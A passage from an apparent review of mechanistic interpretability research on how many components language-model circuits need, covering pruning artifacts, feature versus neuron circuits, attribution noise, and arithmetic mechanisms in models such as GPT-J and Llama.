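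Drori ran pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences. They followed the wrong rule, which the loss on the pruning data did not reveal. Including same-gender sentences in that data would presumably have ruled them out, but a researcher has to think of the alternative rule first. It is also worrying that the seed alone could determine which algorithm the circuit appeared to implement.

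### Rescaling and cancellation

Two mechanisms help to explain how a small circuit can score so well. One is normalization. Before each attention and MLP block, and again before the final logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. In the simplest version, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries:

normalized x = x / √(mean of xᵢ²)

Ablating most of the model leaves a smaller vector, so normalization enlarges whatever remains. Suppose 100 nodes each add 1 unit in the direction that favors the right answer, while everything else in the stream has a length of 1,000 in other directions. The helpful part is then about 10% of the total length. If a circuit keeps 5 of those nodes and ablation reduces the rest of the stream to a length of 50, the helpful part is still about 10%, so after normalization it affects the logits exactly as before. The test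 would count 5 nodes, even though 100 produce the effect in the full model.

Drori found that pruning shrank the residual stream before the final normalization. To stop the normalization from compensating for this, Drori recorded the full model's scaling factors on each input and used them in the pruned model. With the scaling fixed, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss.

The replacement value had a similarly large effect. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, so Drori used it for most experiments. On the simple pronoun task, mean ablation would have produced circuits of about 100 nodes instead of about 10. Drori now thinks the larger circuits may have been more faithful. Because Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, the nonsense result does not directly test their procedure.

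However, their procedure does allow another kind of rescaling. After pruning, Gao and colleagues adjusted the scale and offset of the circuit's final logits to improve its loss, because pruned models were often too confident or not confident enough. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. For the nested-list task, they also rescaled two activations by hand and removed the components that this made redundant. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The parts left out include 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention channels, which 1,217 edges connect to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues checked that simple linear replacements for some of the removed computation raised prediction loss only slightly, so calling it redundant may be fair. But a count of the components the model actually uses would be very different.

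The second mechanism is cancellation between ablated components. Suppose two components outside a circuit both affect the answer, one raising the logit difference by 2 and the other lowering it by 2. Ablating either one alone would change the model's behavior, but ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so the circuit passes the test without including two components that matter. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, an approach that splits a model's weights into simpler pieces, argued that this is a general weakness of ablating many nodes in a large network, because there are so many possible combinations that a search can usually find one whose effects cancel in the way required.

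This problem should be most serious for methods that train the selection directly on the score. Ranking components by attribution scores doesn't involve testing how the ablated components combine, so the resulting circuits are less likely to benefit from cancellation, although they still could by chance. Gao and colleagues report that learned pruning finds far smaller circuits than attribution does. Some of that advantage surely comes from better search, but the replication raises the possibility that some comes from cancellation and rescaling.

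### Stricter tests

The most direct remedy for cancellation is to ablate random subsets of the components outside the circuit instead of all of them. If those components are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter which are present. In the example above, a test that sometimes ablates only one of the two components would expose both. The commenter on Drori's post recommended this approach, or a harsher version in which an adversary chooses the subset, and argued that it would also remove the need to fix the normalization factors.

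Fixing those factors is not enough by itself. Doing so made the circuits better on same-gender sentences in Drori's larger model but worse in the smaller one. Drori used one set of tuned pruning settings for each model and task, so the difference may partly be luck in the settings.

Another possible test is whether a circuit contains the nodes that most damage the full model's performance when ablated one at a time. All the circuits Drori examined did badly on this. But the missing nodes often had activations with no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects that they only keep the network's activations within a normal range. Requiring these nodes would make circuits larger without necessarily making them better explanations of the task. Causal scrubbing may similarly be so strict that no useful circuit can pass.

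Researchers can run some checks without a new metric. They can compare each node's activations in the circuit with its activations in the full model, which is how Drori found the nodes that had changed roles. They can also repeat the search with different seeds and see whether the circuits agree on new kinds of input. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average, and testing a circuit in the form in which it was proposed, so that a circuit defined as a set of edges is tested with edge ablation.

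### Which results still stand

Gao and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the replication. In a separate post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao argues that the main advantage of weight sparsity is that it guarantees few interactions between a model's parts. This guarantee is a property of the trained weights, so it would hold even if every circuit found by pruning were wrong.

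One partial replication also found that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones, but it used a similar pruning method, so both results may depend on flaws in that method. Drori suggests improving the pruning and then repeating the comparison. Until someone does, the 16-fold ratio is best treated as a comparison of the circuits that pruning can find in each model.

Explanations are better supported when they correctly predict the full model's behavior. In the proposed explanation of the nested-list circuit, the model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model use only one. Both predictions were correct, and the second test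 used the unpruned model. Rescaling and cancellation can't account for the second result, because nothing had been ablated.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided task circuits altogether. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero in an otherwise intact model and looked for the tokens where its predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, written as Python functions. To score a rule, they kept the weight only at the tokens where the rule applied:

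recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

A recovery of 100% means the weight was needed only at those tokens. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should repair almost none of the damage. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and applied to no more than half of all tokens. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model mattered almost only on the words "import" and "from".

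On text not used to choose the rules, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably in Gao and colleagues' model, 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in Drori's dense model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Removing one weight hardly changes the size of the residual stream, and there are no other ablated parts to cancel its effect. The difference between sparse and dense models therefore doesn't depend on the weaknesses of pruning.

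These rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes or how many weights a behavior requires. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim think this is partly because their rules could refer only to specific tokens and their neighbors, so a weight that responds to, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person would fail even if its role were simple.

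## How does the count change with the unit?

In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit has 26 attention heads. In Elimadi's further-trained copy of the model, reaching similar faithfulness took 1,000 edges. The tests differed, but much of the gap comes from counting edges instead of heads, since a single head in a late layer has hundreds of incoming edges.

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, shows how far apart the totals can be. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted three kinds of unit in it:

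| Unit | Number in the model | What one unit contains | What a count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head or MLP block | 234 | The whole output of a head, or of a block with 9,216 neurons | Which part of that output the task uses |
| MLP neuron | 239,616 | One activation and the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream | Attention heads, and the connections between neurons |
| SAE feature | 425,984 | One direction and its strength | How the model computes it, and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct |

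Edges show which components communicate, but each edge can carry a whole vector, and a count doesn't reveal what is in it.

The number of features depends on the dictionary size researchers choose, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Li and Subramani also used a larger set of SAEs with 1.7 million features for the same model. Larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several more specific ones. Researchers also choose where to put the SAEs. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places them only at intervals in the residual stream, which makes it practical to study a larger model, but the count then omits anything the model computes between two SAEs.

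### One neuron at several positions

A transformer applies the same neurons at every token position, so each neuron has a separate activation for each token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts every combination of neuron and position as a node. In their circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 of layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars", so it counts as three nodes. Li and Subramani add up a neuron's scores over all positions and would count it once.

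Counting by position tracks where the model uses information, which matters if a neuron does something different at the subject than at the last word. But the count can grow with the length of the prompt even if the same neurons produce the behavior. This method also requires prompts with a fixed template, so that a given position always has the same role.

### The case for features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argued that circuits built from features are much smaller than circuits built from neurons. The paper studied subject-verb agreement, in which a model must continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Three harder versions involve a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", or a prepositional phrase.

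"Sparse Feature Circuits" attached SAEs to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. It scored each feature with integrated gradients, an averaged-gradient method like the one Hanna and colleagues use for edges, and mean-ablated the features below a threshold. About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma 2 2B were enough for most of the performance. Reaching even half of the performance with neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B.

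Crowdworkers also rated the Pythia features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. To keep hand labeling manageable, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B. These circuits include features that detect whether the subject is plural, detect the end of the clause, and promote a matching verb. But both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that they accounted for about a fifth of the performance.

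The faithfulness scores also cover only the last two-thirds of each circuit, because early features tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

### The part that nobody can read

An SAE reconstructs an activation x only approximately:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is its strength, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part the features don't capture. Discarding ε would change the model's behavior, so Marks and colleagues add it back and treat it as a separate node.

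Error nodes make the count hard to interpret. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, an error node is a vector with 2,304 coordinates and no label, yet it counts as one node, just like a feature. The error can also be large. On Li and Subramani's prompts, the SAEs failed to explain 6% of the variance in activations at the first layer and 53% at one of the later layers.

The error also matters for the task. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance dropped severely. Removing only those at attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* found the same severe drop in a Gemma 2 2B circuit for agreement across a relative clause, but restoring a narrow group of features in the later middle layers fully recovered performance. One hypothesis in the post is that the errors contain intermediate versions of features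 that the model builds up over several layers. If so, a feature circuit would be missing some of the steps that produce its features.

Better SAEs may shrink the problem, but it is unclear by how much. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2025) tests two ways to reduce one part of the SAE error. A better procedure for choosing feature strengths helped very slightly, and using the outputs of SAEs in earlier layers helped more.

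### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network, but not how an MLP block turns its input into its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature usually combines a great many neurons. Tracing a path from one feature to the next through an MLP block can therefore involve too many neurons to examine.

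Their alternative is a transcoder, a wider network that learns to imitate the MLP block while keeping only a few of its features active at a time. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the block's input, and a decoder vector d, which the feature adds to the output. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is:

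contribution = (activation of i) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The second factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. Researchers can use it to work out what a feature does in general. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues correctly inferred that a feature in GPT-2 small responds to semicolons in parenthetical citations, without first reading any text that activated it.

"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compared transcoder features with neurons in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, in which the model completes a year. It ranked the features and the neurons of one late MLP block by how much their activations varied across 100 prompts, and kept only the top few. Below 24 units, features preserved more of the model's performance than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because that feature made all years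 more likely by about the same amount. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original block, so the feature count omits the part of the block's computation that the transcoder fails to capture. The method also takes attention patterns as given and doesn't explain how the model computes them.

Ranking by variance may have put the neurons at a disadvantage, because a neuron can vary a lot without affecting the answer. The comparison depends on how well researchers choose the neurons, an issue Arora and colleagues took up.

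### Counting neurons before the output projection

Marks and colleagues used "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of an activation vector, including those of an MLP block's output. In the narrower sense, neurons are the block's intermediate values, which a matrix called the output projection turns into that output.

The count can depend on whether the unit is an MLP neuron or an MLP output coordinate. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately, so a single neuron can become active for one particular kind of input. The output projection then mixes these values, and in Gemma 2 2B it can spread one neuron's contribution over all 2,304 output coordinates. A circuit made of output coordinates may therefore need all of them to keep the effect of one neuron.

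Arora and colleagues compared two units, neurons taken before the projection and output coordinates, on the same four agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was plural. They then kept the top k nodes, mean-ablated the others, and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms on 40 new pairs. When they used integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than the output-coordinate circuits at comparable faithfulness and completeness.

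Their analysis suggests that fewer nodes were needed to add up to the same effect before the projection because the scores there had a wider spread and more extreme values. The highest-scoring output coordinates were nearly all in the last two layers, whereas the highest-scoring neurons were distributed much more evenly through the network.

### A different way to score neurons

Even after this change, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, or RelP, which another group developed at about the same time. It works as follows:

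1. Run the model normally and record its attention patterns, its normalization factors, and the factor by which each MLP's nonlinear function scales its input.
2. Treat all of these as constants when computing gradients, which makes most of the network linear.
3. Halve the gradient wherever the MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activations on the two sentences.

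The third step prevents double counting. Suppose an MLP multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12. The gradient with respect to the first number is 4, so its score is 3 × 4 = 12. The second number's score is also 12, for a total of 24. Halving both scores brings the total back to 12. With this correction, the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer.

RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments, and its simplifications affect only how components are ranked. When Arora and colleagues tested neurons chosen with RelP in the original model, about 200 gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved SAE circuits only slightly at MLP outputs and not at all in the residual stream, so the gap between neuron and SAE circuits closed.

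On these tasks, nearly all of the gap between neuron and feature counts came from where researchers measured the neurons and how they scored them. The choice of layer mattered most, changing the count by a factor of 100, which is as large as the whole gap that Marks and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. RelP removed most of the remaining gap. The two studies' counts aren't directly comparable, however, because the 50,000 neurons in Gemma 2 2B included coordinates of attention outputs and of the residual stream, while the 200 in Llama 3.1 8B are all inside MLP blocks, with every attention head left running.

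RelP seems to matter most for small units. On the circuit benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, which uses edges between heads and MLP blocks, RelP had an average CMD of 0.08 for Llama 3.1, and the simplest attribution score did equally well.

A list of 200 neurons also leaves out their connections. When Arora and colleagues ablated edges among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. They also traced how a version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons with high scores. From these they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, such as neurons for Texas locations or for saying the name of a capital. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

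### A tenfold gap in Gemma 2 2B

Li and Subramani found that feature circuits were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits. Across six tasks in Gemma 2 2B, including addition, IOI and science questions, feature circuits averaged 226 features and neuron circuits averaged 2,242 neurons. Ablating the features did about as much damage as ablating the neurons. They took the neurons from before the output projection, so the choice of layer can't explain the gap.

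The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference either. Arora and colleagues repeated their agreement experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with SAEs from the same public collection that Li and Subramani used, and neurons again came close to features. The two papers used different tasks, though, and agreement may be unusually easy to capture with a few neurons.

The attribution method could account for part of the gap. The counts of 226 and 2,242 come from integrated gradients, and neurons also did somewhat worse with that method in Llama 3.1 8B. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with RelP, but they compared how consistent, damaging and task-specific the circuits are, not how large.

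The papers' different definitions of a circuit are a more likely explanation. Arora and colleagues asked how many nodes are enough to reproduce the behavior. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of units for each example and kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples, so the size of their circuit depends on how many units they started with. For neurons, they started with all 239,616, which gives about 24,000 per example. For features, they started with only the 10,700 to 31,100 whose activation differed between the original and corrupted prompts, which gives about 1,100 to 3,100 per example. They therefore started with 8 to 22 times as many neurons as features, and the final ratio of ten falls within that range.

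The similar damage from ablation doesn't show that all 2,242 neurons are needed, since ablating a few hundred of them might cause most of it. Removing a feature may also be a larger intervention than removing a neuron, because these features come from the residual stream, where one direction can collect contributions from many heads and neurons. Li and Subramani also kept the SAE errors fixed at their original values, so the count of 226 excludes that part of the computation.

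They describe their results as consistent with those of Arora and colleagues, because feature circuits were no more task-specific than neuron circuits and varied only slightly less between examples. Researchers could test whether the tenfold gap is real by ranking neurons and features with RelP on these six tasks and comparing the faithfulness of equally large circuits.

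## How much of a behavior rests on many small contributions?

Most of the counts so far come from ranking components by their effect on a task and stopping at some point in the list. Where researchers stop hardly matters if the effects shrink quickly, but if they shrink slowly, thousands of components with tiny effects can together account for much of the behavior.

### Two rates of decline

Suppose the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small are ranked by effect, and the edge at rank r has an effect proportional to 1/r. The second edge has half the effect of the first, and the hundredth has a hundredth. If effects add up, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/32,491, or about 10.97 times the effect of the first edge. If effects fall as 1/r² instead, the total is only about 1.64 times that of the first edge. The table shows how many edges it takes to reach a given share of each total.

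| Share of the total | Effects fall as 1/r | Effects fall as 1/r² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 135 edges | 1 edge |
| 80% | about 3,600 edges | 3 edges |
| 90% | about 10,900 edges | 6 edges |
| 99% | about 29,100 edges | 61 edges |

In both cases, a chart of the 20 largest edge effects would show a few tall bars followed by short ones. But those 20 edges make up 33% of the total under the first rule and 97% under the second, so the effects can look concentrated in a few edges even when most of the total comes from edges not on the chart.

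Real scores don't have to follow either rule. For the 1,612 active features in Elimadi's standard model, the 1/r rule would put half of the attribution in the top 30 features and 90% in the top 727. In the measured scores, half was in the top 48 and 90% in the top 343, so the scores were more even at the top of the list and fell faster further down than the rule predicts.

### Why effects don't simply add up

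Shares of the total are hard to interpret when some components have negative effects. Suppose four components change the logit difference by 5, 4, −3 and −2. The total is 4, so the first component supplies 125% of it, and "half of the total" has no clear meaning. Using absolute values gives a total of 14 and well-defined shares, but those shares no longer measure how much of the performance each component supplies.

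A component's effect can also change sign from one prompt to the next. A component that raises the logit difference by 2 on one sentence and lowers it by 2 on another has an average effect of zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that such cancellation was frequent on IOI sentences, so they take the absolute value of the effect on each prompt before averaging. This gives the component in the example a score of 2.

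Components also interact. Kramár and colleagues describe a simple model of this:

effect of ablating a set = sum of the individual effects + sum of the interactions between pairs

If either of two heads can supply the same 3-logit signal, their individual effects are zero and their interaction is 3 logits. Something similar happens when later components make up for an ablated one. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so even very weak interactions could add up to more than the individual effects of a long tail.

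### Effects that gradients miss

Researchers have little alternative to attribution scores in large models. Patching each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, would take 2.7 billion runs. But the scores can miss large effects. Kramár and colleagues compared the scores with true patching effects in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes of these misses.

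The first is saturated attention. An attention head turns its raw scores into weights between 0 and 1, and a weight near either end barely changes when the score changes slightly. Suppose a head places a weight of 0.99995 on one token, and patching would lower that token's raw score by 20, reducing the weight to nearly zero. The slope at the starting point is about 0.00005, so a straight-line estimate predicts that the weight will fall by about 0.001, but it actually falls by almost 1. Kramár and colleagues solve this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

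The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about zero. To catch these cases, Kramár and colleagues recompute the score several times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values. This helped most on single prompts. Averaging over many prompts already reduced the problem, because the cancellation tended to be specific to one pair of sentences.

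After these corrections, the scores still missed a small minority of components. But even a few mistakes can distort the estimate of a circuit's size. If an important edge ranks 10,000th because its gradient was near zero, a researcher who adds edges in order of rank will include thousands of useless ones before reaching it. The circuit will then seem to need all of these edges, even though adding the one important edge would have been enough.

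Kramár and colleagues also offer a way to check for missed effects. They set aside the top-ranked components, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the average result when a given component is in the subset with the average when it isn't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed. This limit applies to each component separately, so if 100,000 neurons remain and none has an effect above 0.0001, their combined effect could still be as large as 10.

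### Noise in the scores

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects for every edge in GPT-2 small on IOI and the greater-than task to measure how much each edge's effect varies from sentence to sentence. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. For gradient-based approximations of these effects, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to the existing variation.

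Averaging over 100 sentences reduces this noise to an error of about 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. That is small enough to identify the strongest edges but not to rank the weak ones. Under the 1/r rule, the edges at ranks 1,000 and 1,100 differ by only 9%, so a circuit that stops at rank 1,000 includes many edges by chance.

Méloux and colleagues found that circuits change when the data change. They resampled each dataset 100 times, repeated the search each time, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

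Many of these circuits also matched the full model poorly, which makes the result harder to interpret. The circuits from resampled data disagreed with the model on 44% of inputs on average. When Méloux and colleagues compared search settings on IOI in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Larger and more faithful circuits might be more stable. Méloux and colleagues also note that their measure treats all edges equally, so a stable core could be hidden among weak edges that vary between circuits.

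### Telling a tail from noise

Noise in the scores can look like a long tail of small contributions. Suppose 100 edges each have a true effect of 1 and the other 32,391 have no effect, but every score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The errors would roughly cancel in a plain sum, because they are as often negative as positive, but their absolute values add up to about 258. The edges with no effect would then make up 72% of the total attribution.

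Using more prompts shrinks these errors, but only if researchers average the signed scores before taking absolute values. Taking absolute values on each prompt, as Kramár and colleagues do, preserves real effects that change sign across prompts, but also the errors. A simple check is to choose the edges on half of the prompts and re-estimate their signed effects on the other half. If a group of edges is irrelevant, its average effect on the second half should be close to zero.

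Testing each edge for statistical significance requires a correction for the number of tests. Without one, about 1,600 of 32,491 irrelevant edges would pass by chance at the usual 5% level. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) proposes that statisticians develop such corrections for studies that screen thousands of neurons.

The most direct test of the tail of low-ranked components is to ablate all of it at once and run the model on new prompts. If performance falls, something in the tail matters, however noisy the scores are. Researchers can then ablate random halves of the tail. If the tail consists of many small contributions, ablating any half should do similar damage. If it contains a few strong components that the ranking missed, the damage should vary widely depending on which half they fall in. Either could explain why Elimadi measured a rise from 4,000 to 16,000 edges between 90%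 and 95% faithfulness.

### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

Arithmetic is a useful test case because it has exact answers and well-known algorithms, yet models seem to spread the computation over thousands of neurons. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. They used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems with operands from 0 to 300, and kept only those the model answered correctly.

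In Llama3-8B, the first MLP block adds numerical information to each operand. A few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks from layer 16 onward produce the answer. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20. With these heads and all the MLP blocks, the average faithfulness is 0.96.

Nikankin and colleagues then looked inside the later MLP blocks. They kept the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, for a total of 3,200 per operation, and sorted them into five kinds of heuristic:

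- **Range:** an operand or the result lies in a certain interval.
- **Remainder:** an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- **Digit pattern:** an operand or the result contains certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- **Identical operands:** both operands are the same number.
- **Several results:** the neuron promotes two to four unrelated answers. This kind occurs only in division.

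To label a neuron, Nikankin and colleagues compared the problems that activated it most with the problems that a rule would select, and counted a match if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. They matched 91% of the neurons to a rule, though a neuron can match several. They had no known correct labels, so they set the threshold by estimating the errors manually.

Two ablation experiments tested the labels. The first ablated every neuron of one type, such as those that respond to an even first operand. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit those neurons' rule, and by less on other problems. The second used a problem's numbers to work out which rules should apply, then ablated neurons that follow those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. The labels therefore predict which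 neurons matter for a particular problem.

This account explains the model's mistakes less well. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected that a problem might fail because too few rules applied to it. In total, the matching neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less when the model was wrong, so their strength seems to matter more than their number.

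The faithfulness score also leaves unclear how much accuracy the selected neurons explain, because it uses the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, this ratio is 0.95 even though the model gives the wrong answer.

### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the same ability with one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the models represent a number a by nine values:

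a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, at a position that repeats every T steps. The circle for T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle for T = 10 gives the last digit. Together with the straight-line term a, the circles form a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as on a clock. For 37 + 48, the angles on the circle for T = 10 are 252° and 288°. They add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180° and corresponds to a last digit of 5. On the circle for T = 100, the angles of 133.2° and 172.8° add up to 306°, which corresponds to 85. Neighboring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so the circles with smaller T help to separate them.

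To test the helix representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number and patched in activations for the original one. The real activations raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34, and activations rebuilt from the helix formula raised it by up to 7.21, 86% as much. A general-purpose compression to nine dimensions raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than this compression on three other tasks, including integer division, so it does not completely describe how GPT-J represents numbers.

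Even an account that uses the helix needs many neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the top 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) and replaced the rest with their averages. The model then completed 80% of the problems. About 700 of these neurons produced 80% of the group's direct effect on the logits. That is close to the roughly 760 that the 1/r rule predicts, so the direct effects have a long tail, although one point can't establish the shape of the whole curve.

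They then replaced each neuron's input value with a formula built from the same four periods. The formulas performed roughly 75% as well as the real values. If that ratio holds for all 4,587 neurons, the formulas would solve about 60% of the problems. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, so the whole set has about 124,000. The neurons follow a common pattern, but describing them takes far more than the nine values that represent a number.

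The ablations also show that the choice of measure matters when counting small contributions. Ablating some neurons raised the correct answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these ablations helped the correct answer a great deal on some problems and not at all on others. Measuring contributions by logits would therefore give a different circuit than measuring them by accuracy.

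Kantamneni and Tegmark found MLP blocks that receive the two numbers' helices and produce the helix for the sum, but they could not isolate how the blocks combine the two, which is the central step of the algorithm. GPT-J's mistakes offer some indirect support for the algorithm. Its wrong answers were off by exactly 10 in 74% of cases, as one might expect if the model computes the last digit separately from the rest.

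### One mechanism or two?

Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features are only part of a larger collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see a definite algorithm. But many of the rules are what we would expect to find in individual neurons that read from the helix. Suppose a neuron computes cos(2π(s − 2)/5), where s is the sum. It is most active when s is 2, 7, 12 and so on, so it fits the rule "remainder 2 when divided by 5". A neuron for results between 150 and 180 is harder to explain this way. It would also need the helix's straight-line term, because 65 and 165 fall at the same point on a circle with a period of 100.

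The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the neurons work together. In the account based on independent rules, each neuron separately makes certain answers slightly more likely. In the rotation account, neurons with the same period must combine into a vector that points at the correct angle.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found such coordination in Llama 3.1 8B. It examined 28 neurons in layer 18 that the model uses for ordinary addition and for questions like what time it will be four hours after 18:00. The outputs of neurons with the same period added up to a vector whose angle encoded the answer. Two of the neurons had a period of 2. Setting both to zero on questions about months moved probability to neighboring months, for example from the fifth month to the fourth or sixth. These two neurons fit either account, because they can be read as a rule about odd and even numbers or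 as the smallest circle of the helix.

This supports the idea that the two accounts describe one mechanism at different levels, at least for these neurons. But 28 neurons in one layer are far fewer than the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues kept for each operation. The smaller set may also be hard to find by its effects. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by a gradient-based score, and the top 40 for addition included only 17 of the 28. The score may have missed the other 11, or they may contribute little, since the 28 were originally chosen by the direction of each neuron's output, not the size of its effect.

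The rules also seem less fixed than their labels suggest. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* examined the neurons in Llama3-8B that are shared across problems written in symbols, in words and as code. Only 54% of these neurons kept exactly the same kinds of heuristic for addition, and the average across the four operations was 31%. The labels still overlapped considerably between formats, so the neurons did not change roles completely. A neuron that takes input from several parts of the helix might receive different labels as the balance between them shifts, but nobody has shown that this explains the changes.

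Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of model. The helix for the sum explains less in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses additional or modified algorithms. A direct test would replace the activations of the same neurons in one model, first with values predicted by the rules and then with values predicted by the helix, and compare how many problems the model gets right each time. The rules would first need to specify how strongly a neuron is active, because their labels currently specify only when it is active.

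## Does one example need fewer components than the whole task?

A task can involve thousands of components even if the model uses only a few of them on any one input. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 matters for 226 − 68 = 158 but not for 12 + 5 = 17. If researchers average its effect over many problems, it gets a small score, and so do the neurons for other ranges. A long tail of small average scores might therefore come from pooling different problems.

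Each example's circuit contains the components the model uses on that input. The consensus set contains the components that appear in at least a stated share of these circuits, such as half. The union contains every component that appears in any of them.

Suppose a model uses 10 components on each sentence in a dataset. Four are always the same, and the other six come at random from a pool of 300, perhaps because they respond to particular names. The consensus set has 4 components. The union has about 59 after 10 sentences, about 264 after 100, and eventually 304. If each component has an effect of 1 whenever the model uses it, the four shared ones have an average effect of 1 and each of the others has an average of 0.02. It takes 254 components to account for 90% of the total average effect, though the model uses only 10 on any one sentence.

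If a set of components passes a test on every example in a task, it passes on any single example, so one example can't need more components than the whole task under the same test. It could need almost as many, or far fewer.

### Which components recur

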